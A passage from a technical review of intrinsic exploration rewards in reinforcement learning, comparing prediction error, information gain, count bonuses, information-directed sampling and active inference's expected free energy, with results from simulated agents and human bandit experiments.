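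That year Burda and colleagues also introduced random network distillation (RND). A network with fixed, random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The reward is the second network's error. The target contains no randomness, since the same observation always produces the same list. The error falls as an observation becomes familiar, but every frame of static is new, so the error can stay high until the second network learns to handle static in general.

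Hou and colleagues compared RND and other bonuses with their own method, learning progress monitoring, which rewards the agent when its model's predictions improve. In one test the agent controlled a car in a valley, with three rewards placed at random locations in each run. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

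| Intrinsic reward | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 91% | 13% |
| Distance from earlier observations in the episode | 82% | 54% |
| Learning progress monitoring | 77% | 67% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |

Prediction error and disagreement performed equally well without noise, but disagreement performed far better with it. Disagreement approximates information gain, so this is fairly direct evidence that seeking information protects an agent from being distracted by a noisy television. The protection is incomplete, since the agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement still lost a third of its coverage. Learning progress monitoring lost only 12%, but its lead over the ensemble with noise is well within the variation between its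 own runs, which had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions, agents using learning progress monitoring visited more positions than agents using the other methods when one wall showed static (1,434) and when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, the method based on distance from earlier observations did slightly better. On three Atari games, each with and without noise, learning progress monitoring scored highest in four of the six conditions. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it began to score within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million.

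### Information against simpler bonuses

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare information gain directly with a simple bonus for rarely visited states. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, did so in a small grid world with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice, on which the agent moved unpredictably. The agent rewarded for information gain explored more thoroughly than the one rewarded for visiting rare states, both when it kept a table of transitions and when it learned its own representation from images. With the table, it discovered more states in 10,000 steps than any other agent tested. But it died repeatedly because it kept trying to learn the odds of its movements on the ice and slid into the lava. Learning the odds of a random process provides information, so an agent rewarded only for information has no reason to avoid the ice. Adding a reward for control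 over what happens next reduced discoveries but improved the ratio of discoveries to deaths.

The two agents measured different things. The table-based agent estimated how much a transition would change its predictions. The image-based agent's reward was the KL divergence between its estimates of the new state before and after seeing the image. This is information about the agent's current state, just as looking at a rolled die reveals which face is up, and it does not necessarily run out as the agent learns how the world works. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) also calculate the gain about an internal state, in a maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. Agents that used this gain to choose moves learned the maze's layout better than agents that often headed for a reward, but the study did not include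 a simpler exploration bonus.

Agents can also explore well with simple bonuses that don't estimate information gain. Meng and Cui combined prediction error with a bonus for rare situations. On Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-jointed arm, agents with this combination explored substantially more efficiently than agents with RND (a standard prediction-error method) or a bonus based on distance to the nearest earlier observations. They were not consistently better on a version of the car in the valley. Meng and Cui suggest that their method, which also learns a compressed description of each observation, helps most when observations are large or the environment is complicated.

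## What an agent that maximises information ends up doing

When a program explores badly, the cause may be its estimate of the reward, the way it learned its policy, or the reward itself. Several theorists have studied the reward on its own by asking what an agent would do if it could maximise that reward perfectly.

### Planning for information

Unlike ordinary rewards, information gains add up only on average. Suppose the 90% witness answers the same question with "yes" and then "no". The first answer gives an information gain of 0.531 bits, measured by KL divergence, and the second gives 0.737, for a total of 1.27 bits. But the inquirer is back at even odds, so the KL divergence between the original and final beliefs is zero. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) proves that the sum of the gains and the divergence between the original and final beliefs are equal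 in expectation. An agent can therefore add up expected gains like ordinary rewards when it plans, even though the gains it actually receives may not sum to the overall change in its beliefs.

To find the best plan for a fixed number of steps, the agent works backwards from the last one, using the rule

value of an action = its expected information gain + expected value of the best plan that could follow it

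Sun and colleagues prove that choosing the action with the highest value at every step yields the most expected information over the agent's lifetime. The calculation soon becomes impossible, because looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by the number of actions times the number of possible observations. With 2 actions and 60 possible observations, five steps involve about 25 billion combinations. Their faster method treats the agent's current estimates as correct and the current expected gains as fixed rewards, solves this simpler problem, and starts again after the next observation. They prove that its values converge to the exact ones if random moves can take the agent from any state to any other.

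One test of the method used a simulated world with two clusters of five states, where moves had random results, joined by a predictable corridor of 50 states. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the planning agent gathered information fastest, especially early on. A greedy agent also travelled between the clusters, because moves along the corridor gave some information while it was still unfamiliar. But an agent that used Q-learning, with the information from each step as its reward, stayed in the first cluster. The corridor's moves soon became predictable and stopped giving reward, while moves inside the cluster continued to give it.

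If an agent has an unlimited lifetime, its total information gain may be infinite whatever it does, so the total can't always be used to choose between actions. Tossing a coin of unknown bias, for example, provides about 4.4 bits in 1,000 tosses and 9.4 in a million, with no upper limit. Sun and colleagues therefore discount later gains, as if the agent might have to stop at any step. Discounting still fails if the world offers new experiments whose information grows fast enough, such as an endless row of gambling machines with more and more possible outcomes.

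### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed an agent that seeks only to learn which environment it is in. Its list of candidate environments may be infinite, and the environments may respond at random. They prove that the agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. The intuition comes from another form of Lindley's measure, which appears in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017):

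EIG = Σ P(*h*) × D(what *h* predicts ‖ the average prediction)

The expected information gain from a course of action is zero only if all the environments that the agent still considers possible give the same probabilities for what it would observe. So if no course of action offers any more information, the agent has no doubt left about what each would lead to, apart from irreducible randomness.

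The agent also does not mistake noise for information, unlike Orseau's 2011 agent, which sought surprise. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau acknowledged that the earlier agent might stare at an untuned television forever.

Orseau and colleagues also prove that the 2013 agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could learn little more. Mantiuk and colleagues' information-seeking agent kept sliding into lava, but this does not contradict the proof, because each death only ended an episode and the agent then started again.

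Their guarantee about untaken actions covers only actions the agent could still take from its present position. An agent that passed up a one-time chance to learn something can satisfy the guarantee and still know less than it could have.

### Evidence that can stand in for other evidence

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, account for such lost chances by comparing policies from the start. Suppose someone has only the record of actions and observations from policy A and doesn't know which possible world the agents are in. They try to produce a record like policy B's, tossing coins if necessary. A is at least as good as B if a long enough record from A lets them do this in every world, to any desired accuracy. A strictly dominates B if, in addition, B is not at least as good as A. This standard extends Blackwell's idea of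 a garbled copy to agents that act over time.

For each possible world, Viteri and colleagues take the largest difference between the probabilities that the genuine and manufactured records give to any event. The error is the largest of these differences across all worlds. Replacing a reliable yes-or-no answer with a coin toss gives an error of 1/2.

### The alarm and the display

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play does not reveal this, but it keeps the display on. The agent can then press either of two buttons, and the display shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour that depends on a coin toss. The agent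 can hear the alarm in both modes.

Inspection strictly dominates play. The inspecting agent knows how the display works, so it can simulate a realistic record of digits and colours and add the alarm signals it has heard. The playing agent cannot work out the answer to the opening question, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may ring later or never ring. In one of those two cases, the playing agent's error is at least 1/2.

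Several common rewards nevertheless lead a perfect maximiser to choose play:

- **Count bonus.** After inspection, nearly every observation is a blank, so the bonus for rare observations dwindles. Over 64 steps the inspecting agent collects less than 17, while an agent that keeps pressing one button collects about 24. For any deadline of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection.
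- **Surprise.** The opening observation is worth 2 bits in either mode. After that, the colour is worth another bit each time the display changes, and a blank display is worth nothing. Making the agent more patient does not change its choice.
- **Empowerment.** This is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will then observe, and it measures control. The agent can choose the digit, which is worth 1 bit, but it cannot affect a blank display. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world, an agent that kept a table of transitions and sought only empowerment never left its starting place.

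An agent that maximises information gain chooses to inspect, both when it has a deadline and when it discounts later gains. In the example, it thinks the alarm is as likely to ring as not, so inspecting gives it 1 bit of information immediately.

Schmidhuber's compression progress fails in a simpler example. One of two buttons reveals an unknown bit and the other gives the result of a coin toss, and every later observation repeats the first. If the designer fixes the compressor without knowing which button is which, a policy's expected reward does not depend on which button reveals the bit. So in one of the two arrangements, a policy that presses the coin-toss button gets the maximum expected reward.

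### Four bits at once or three in stages

Belief-change rewards can also favour the worse evidence. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, four unknown bits determine which of sixteen equally likely worlds the agent is in. The agent can see all four bits at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted total reward under four measures of how far each observation moves the agent's beliefs.

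| Reward for each change in belief | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared changes in the probabilities) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in their square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute (absolute changes in the probabilities) | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Seeing all four bits is clearly better, since it includes everything that the stages reveal. But an agent that maximises the Hellinger or absolute reward, both of which come from Orseau and colleagues' paper, chooses the stages. Each bit rules out half the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, so the absolute changes add up to 1 every time, or 3 in all. When the agent learns everything at once, fifteen worlds fall from 1/16 to zero and one rises from 1/16 to 1, which adds up to only 1.88. (The absolute reward is impact, the measure from the experiments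 on Vuma, with a sum over the hypotheses in place of an average.)

Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their expected totals depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and at the end, so a longer path adds nothing to the expected reward. The Hellinger and absolute rewards do lead to inspection in the alarm example, so a reward that works there may still fail elsewhere.

### Finitely and infinitely many worlds

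Viteri and colleagues prove that if policy A strictly dominates policy B, then A has the higher expected total information gain, provided that the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them a nonzero probability. The result also holds for the Brier reward, and for any other reward whose expected total is the rise in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. So a perfect maximiser of information never chooses a policy when another available policy would give it strictly better evidence.

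The proof shows that if B gains almost as much information as A, one can rebuild A's record from B's with a small average error. The error in any one world is at most this average divided by that world's probability. If the least likely world has a probability of 1/16, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in any world.

With infinitely many worlds there may be no least likely one, and the argument breaks down. In the example, the alarm could ring after any delay, with probability 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second and so on, and probability 1/2 of never ringing. This distribution has an entropy of 2 bits, and every policy gains all of it in the end. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that plays and listens is about 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring, and its expected uncertainty shrinks towards zero. An agent that cares only about the eventual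 total is therefore indifferent between inspecting and playing, although if it plays, its error in reproducing the inspection answer stays at 1/2 in the worst case.

This failure is narrower than the others. It requires an agent that does not mind how long it waits, and a standard that gives full weight to worlds the agent considers almost impossible. Any deadline or discount makes the agent inspect.

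The theorem also extends to some infinite sets of worlds, if the prior has finite entropy and the set includes its own limits. As the delay grows, the alarm worlds approach a world in which inspection announces an alarm that never rings, but the set does not include that world.

For cases the theorem does not cover, Viteri and colleagues construct a score that always rises when exploration strictly improves. The score is a weighted sum of a policy's errors in reproducing a long list of other experiments. But they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy, because a policy might wait to look until a computer program finishes, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish.

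### Twenty-two planning problems

They also tested two finite versions of the score on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. One version minimised the average error in reproducing 128 three-step experiments, and the other minimised the largest of those errors. A computer found the best three-step policies from the exact probabilities, so the agents did no learning. The researchers then measured each policy's largest error on 32,768 four-step experiments that had not been used to choose it.

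The average-error policy beat the Brier policy in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. It won six cases, tied one and lost 15 against a policy that minimised the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy. The median difference in error was only 0.003, and in 21 of the 22 cases neither policy's evidence could reproduce the other's.

The researchers then allowed more steps and counted the cases in which a policy could reproduce all six three-step reference experiments to within an error of 0.02.

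| What the policy does | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Maximises the Brier reward | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Maximises the count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Acts at random | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Minimises the average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Minimises the largest error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Information gain did better than the count bonus when agents had more than three steps, but policies that targeted the errors directly did much better at five steps. Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after inspecting the cases, which weakens the evidence. Their score did not pass an earlier benchmark, whose test for success they had fixed in advance. It had no wins, five ties and five losses against the Brier reward on ten sets of worlds.

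### Information that renews itself

Information gain also depends on what the agent is trying to learn. With Belikov's fair die, an agent that wants to know which face is up gains 2.58 bits from every throw, so it can go on throwing for ever. An agent that wants to know the bias of an unfamiliar die, and at first treats every bias as equally likely, gains about 18 bits from a thousand throws. By then another throw adds less than 0.004 bits, because the gain per throw is roughly inversely proportional to the number of throws so far. The agent will soon find more to learn elsewhere.

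Both calculations are correct, since each throw creates a new unknown. They differ in whether the agent is learning about passing states or fixed laws. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) uses "knowledge seeking" to mean gaining information about the parameters that define an environment, which is what the agent of Orseau and colleagues seeks. By the standard of Viteri and colleagues, throwing a die known to be fair adds no evidence, because anyone can produce an equally good record with another die.

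Belikov calls the trap "camping on a toy". He thinks that it affects all information-based rewards and that changing the agent probably cannot remove it. He proposes changing the environment instead, so that actions use up energy, an agent short of energy loses precise control of its movements, and rivals compete for food. He has not yet run these experiments, and a well-fed agent could still return to its die. His diagnosis is also too broad, because rewarding information about fixed laws removes this trap.

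However, a reward for learning laws undervalues information about passing states. A driver who glances in the mirror learns almost nothing about the laws of traffic but needs to know where the other cars are. The distinction between states and laws is also not fixed. If a die's bias drifts as its edges wear down, the bias is a passing state, and an agent can keep gaining information by measuring it again.

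## Trading information against reward

A gambler has two slot machines and wants to win as often as possible. Machine A pays out on half its plays. Machine B is either good, paying on three plays in four, or bad, paying on one in four, and the gambler puts the chance that it is good at 40%. B therefore pays 45% of the time on average, so A is the better bet for a single play. But only a play of B gives information about which machine is better, 0.18 bits on average. Researchers call such choices bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine.

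### Regret

Regret is the payoff of the best action minus the payoff of the action taken. Playing A when B is good, or B when B is bad, gives the gambler an average of 0.25 fewer wins per play. The expected regret of playing A is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 wins, and that of playing B is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

Whether the gambler should give up the extra 0.05 depends on how many plays are left. With one or two left, the gambler should play A, but with three or more they should start with B, because they can stay with B after a win and go back to A after a loss. Researchers can calculate the best plan for two machines, but the calculation is infeasible for most larger problems, so they look for simpler rules.

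### Paying for bits

Russo and Van Roy proposed such a rule in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014). For each action, the agent calculates

information ratio = (expected regret)² / (expected bits gained about which action is best)

and takes the action, or random mixture of actions, with the smallest ratio. At a 40% chance that B is good, the ratio is 0.15² / 0.18 = 0.12 for B. It is infinite for A, which provides no bits. Mixing in some plays of A doesn't lower the ratio, so the gambler plays B.

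If the chance that B is good is only 20%, the expected regret is 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B, and playing B gains 0.12 bits. Always playing B gives a ratio of 0.33. Playing it at random a third of the time gives an average regret of 0.10, a gain of 0.04 bits and a ratio of 0.24, the minimum. Russo and Van Roy prove that a mixture of two actions is always enough to reach the minimum. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) applies the rule when the best action depends on circumstances that vary from round to round. Its algorithm finds the mixture by checking every pair of actions, and if no action offers any information, it takes the one with the least expected regret.

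Choosing at random helps the gambler avoid two failures. If a rule always picks A when the gambler believes B has a 20% chance of being good, the gambler learns nothing, keeps the same belief and plays A for ever, even if B is good. If the rule instead picks B at every belief above zero, the gambler never gives up on B, even if it is bad. A rule based on the value of information from one play also fails at 20%. A single win would raise the chance that B is good to only 43%, and the gambler would still prefer A, so the rule gives the play no value. Several wins in a row would change the decision, and the information ratio counts each win's contribution in advance.

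The ratio also limits the total regret. On each play, the squared regret equals the ratio times the bits gained. The bits about the best action cannot add up, on average, to more than the agent's initial entropy about which action is best. Together these facts give

expected regret over *T* plays ≤ √(Ψ × H × *T*)

where Ψ is the average ratio and H is that initial entropy. If payoffs differ by at most 1 and information is measured in natural units, Russo and Van Roy show that their rule keeps the ratio at or below half the number of actions. For the two machines, with even odds that B is good, the bound is 26 wins over 1,000 plays and 83 over 10,000. A gambler who stayed with A could expect to lose 125 and 1,250.

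### A map that pays nothing

The bound also holds for an older rule, Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best if it were true. Agents that follow optimistic rules instead take the action with the highest payoff that is still plausible. Neither kind of agent ever takes an action it knows cannot be the best.

That can be expensive. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes and goes back into the same box after each round. In every round the agent either opens a box, winning 1 if the coin is there, or reads a map that pays nothing and shows where the coin is. Opening a box has a ratio of 0.875² / 0.544 = 1.41, and reading the map has a ratio of 1² / 3 = 0.33. An agent using information-directed sampling reads the map, loses one round and wins every round after that. Agents using the other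 two rules open an average of 3.5 empty boxes first, or 499.5 if there are 1,000 boxes. (In the version by Russo and Van Roy, the revealing action pays a little, but never as much as the right choice.)

The ratio counts only bits about which action is best, not about the world as a whole. Otherwise the agent might give up reward for knowledge it cannot use. Suppose a shop can show a customer any selection from its catalogue, and the customer picks the item they like most. The shop earns a reward of 1 if that item is their favourite in the whole catalogue, 1/2 if it is their second favourite, and so on. The shop should always show everything. But if its program maximises reward plus a fixed bonus for each bit about the customer's tastes, and the catalogue is large enough, the program will hide the customer's favourite to discover their second favourite, then hide both to discover the third.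 Under information-directed sampling there is nothing to learn, because the best selection is already known to be the whole catalogue.

### Too greedy, and sometimes too curious

The rule does not depend on how many plays remain. At a 40% chance that B is good, it picks B even on the last play, when the information is no longer useful. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, compared rules of this type with the best possible plan in problems small enough to solve. They gave each play a fixed chance of being the last and adjusted the information measure to account for this. They also varied the exponent in the ratio, so that an agent could minimise the squared regret per bit, the plain regret per bit or the regret alone.

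When one machine pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the gambler doesn't know which is which, playing either one is equally informative. The best plan is therefore to play whichever seems better, and every version of the ratio leads to that plan. Total regret never exceeds about one win, however long the game lasts.

In the gambler's original problem, where A's payout is known, even the best plan's total regret grows with the logarithm of the game's length. Both ratios made agents too greedy there, though plain regret per bit came closer to the best plan than the squared version did. If each play has a 1% chance of being the last, the best plan is to keep trying B until the chance that it is good falls below 2.8%, but an agent using plain regret per bit stops at about 6%. In some problems where both payouts were uncertain, plain regret per bit led to too much exploration.

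In reinforcement learning, unlike in bandit problems, an action also changes the agent's situation. Hirling and colleagues think that reinforcement learning problems call for a different definition of information gain. In an extension that Xiuyuan Lu, Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues proposed in 2023, the designer picks a learning target, which can be simpler than the best policy, and the ratio uses the bits gained about that target. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, describe related work that treats the target as a compressed summary and balances its size against the performance it allows. If 1,000 routes are almost equally fast, an agent needs up to 10 bits to identify the fastest but none to settle for any of them.

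### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, adds information to reward instead of dividing one by the other. It represents an agent's goals as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which preferred outcomes have high probability. The agent scores each action by its expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(expected log probability of the outcome under the preferences) − (expected information gain)

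and favours the action with the lowest score. The same quantity can be split differently, using Lindley's third formula. It equals the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, called risk, plus the expected noise in the observations, called ambiguity.

In the eight-box example, two agents can now either open a box or ask a truthful witness the halving question. Both score finding the coin at 2 in natural units and hearing an answer at 0, so under their preferences, finding the coin is 7.4 times as probable as hearing an answer. One agent scores an empty box at 0 and the other at −6. The table adds each action's preference score to its information gain, and the action with the higher total has the lower expected free energy.

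| Boxes left | Open a box (empty scores 0) | Open a box (empty scores −6) | Ask the halving question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 + 0.38 = 0.63 | −5.00 + 0.38 = −4.62 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06 | −4.00 + 0.56 = −3.44 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.00 + 0.69 = 1.69 | −2.00 + 0.69 = −1.31 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't mind opening empty boxes asks one question and then starts opening boxes, while an agent that does mind asks three questions first and opens only the right box.

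The first agent's choice depends on the size of the scores, and it would open a box at once if finding the coin scored 20 instead of 2. Information-directed sampling would make the same choice if every payoff were multiplied by ten, because every ratio would be multiplied by 100 and their order would not change. Expected free energy also has the form that Russo and Van Roy criticise in the shop example, since it counts information about the state of the world whether or not that information is relevant to the decision.

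### Derived or stipulated?

Supporters of active inference often claim that the information term follows from a more basic principle. In their theory of perception, an agent adjusts its beliefs to minimise variational free energy, which is never less than the surprise of its observations. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy now must also minimise the free energy it expects in the future. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) offers a derivation from physics, in which expected free energy specifies the most likely path of a system that acts on its surroundings.

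*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) argues that expected free energy is not variational free energy extended into the future. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) argues that a genuine extension should measure how far the agent's beliefs diverge from its model of future states and should put a bound on the probability of future observations, and that expected free energy does neither. The 2020 paper constructs what it considers the natural extension and proves that expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain. On this view, the agent's curiosity comes from how expected free energy is defined. A large change of belief counts as a cost in variational free energy but as a benefit in expected free energy. The 2020 paper also proposes another objective that keeps the information-seeking term and, it argues,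 has a sounder origin.

Sweeney and colleagues take a middle position. They call the minimisation of expected free energy "a modeling postulate", comparable to the assumption that people maximise expected utility, but say that its form is not arbitrary, citing the derivation from physics. They show that decision theory, optimal control and reinforcement learning can be written in a similar form, in which an agent minimises an expected loss plus a penalty for departing from its habits. However, only active inference includes information gain as an explicit term.

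Even a successful derivation from physics would describe how certain systems tend to behave, and would not show that an agent does better by giving a unit of information the same weight as a unit of preference. The two terms share a unit because both are logarithms of probabilities, but this doesn't make them equally valuable. In practice, modellers often adjust the weight. *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks* (Tang, Sergeant-Perthuis and Colliaux, 2026) models single-celled algae that swim towards light and sometimes tumble into a new direction. The score is expected reward plus a weight times information gain, with the weight set to 0.3 in one simulation and 6.83 in another. In the model, tumbling helps a cell find out whether the light is ahead or behind. The model reproduced real algae's alignment with the light about as accurately as models without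 any inference, so the match is not evidence that algae seek information.

### Three balls and a hidden rule

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the information terms help in a simulated puzzle. An agent has to name the correct colour after looking at three coloured balls, of which it can see only one at a time. If the centre ball is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball. If it is green, the answer is green, and if it is blue, the answer is the colour of the right ball. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules and learns from being told whether its answer was correct.

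The agent's score included terms for information about the colours of the balls, the probabilities linking situations to feedback, and which of the 81 rules was true. The agent adopted a rule when the odds in its favour passed about nine million to one. In 64 games, it took an average of 19.4 rounds to find the rule with all three terms and 28.5 with information about the colours alone. Correct answers minus wrong ones averaged 150 with all three terms and 89 with the colour term alone. An agent with no information terms averaged 51 and failed to find the rule within 64 rounds in about half the games. Even with all three terms, the agent failed in one game because it settled on a false rule after six rounds.

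These differences are large, but we can learn little from them about trading information against reward. Until it adopted a rule, the agent had no preference between being right and being wrong, so it explored first and collected rewards afterwards. It also received a list of hypotheses that included the true one. Without the assumptions that produced this list, there were 2⁴³² possible rules. Once the agent knew the rule, information and reward competed in principle. In one example, it kept naming the right colour while also looking at the remaining ball, which had no bearing on the answer. There was no penalty for looking, so it lost no reward.

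In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) combined the two kinds of reward throughout training. Their simulated robot had wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors. It heard commands made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "push left", "red" and "pillar", and a second voice that named whatever it had just done. It was rewarded for carrying out the command, for varying its movements and, in some versions, for how much each observation changed its beliefs. The researchers trained ten robots per version on 60 of the 180 possible commands and tested them on the other 120.

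After 60,000 rounds of training, robots that were curious about all their senses, including the second voice, carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands. Robots curious only about sight, touch and arm position did less well, and those with no curiosity reward carried out 41%. But the last group reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds, so curiosity roughly halved the training needed and had little effect on what the robots could eventually do. Even fully curious robots succeeded on just 29% of untrained commands when there were only four verbs, four colours and three shapes.

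### How people explore when points are at stake

In ordinary gambling games, it is hard to tell whether people seek information. They play machines that have paid well more often, so the machine they know least about is usually also one that has paid badly. In 2014 the psychologist Robert Wilson and four colleagues designed the horizon task to separate information from reward. Players see two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. They must first make four assigned plays, either two on each machine or three on one and one on the other. They then get either one free choice or six. Since players have the same evidence in both kinds of game, any difference in their first free choice must come from the number of choices left.

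With six choices ahead, players were more likely to pick the machine they had seen only once, as if it carried a bonus for information. Psychologists call this directed exploration. Players also showed more random exploration, picking the machine with the lower average more often even when they had seen each machine twice.

The next play provides the same number of bits in both kinds of game, so a fixed bonus for information would not change with the number of choices left. An agent that uses information-directed sampling, or that looks only one step ahead to minimise expected free energy, would also choose the same way in both. People behaved more like the gambler who tries machine B only if at least three plays remain, so in this task they seem to value information largely for its later use, as the value of information implies. The extra randomness is harder to interpret. It produces information,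 but it may also arise because people take less care over one choice in six than over a single choice that decides the game.

In 2018, Samuel Gershman separated the two kinds of exploration by how each responds to uncertainty. An optimistic rule favours the machine whose payoff is more uncertain, so choices should depend on the difference in uncertainty between the machines. Under Thompson sampling, choices should become more random as total uncertainty rises. He found both effects, which suggests that people combine the two strategies.

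Other evidence suggests that directed and random exploration are distinct. In 2017, Wojciech Zajkowski, Małgorzata Kossut and Wilson used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the right frontopolar cortex, a region at the front of the brain. This reduced directed exploration but not random exploration. That year, Leah Somerville and colleagues tested 149 people aged 12 to 28 on a version of the horizon task. The tendency to seek information specifically when more choices lay ahead emerged during adolescence. People also chose more randomly when more choices lay ahead, but this increase was about the same at every age.
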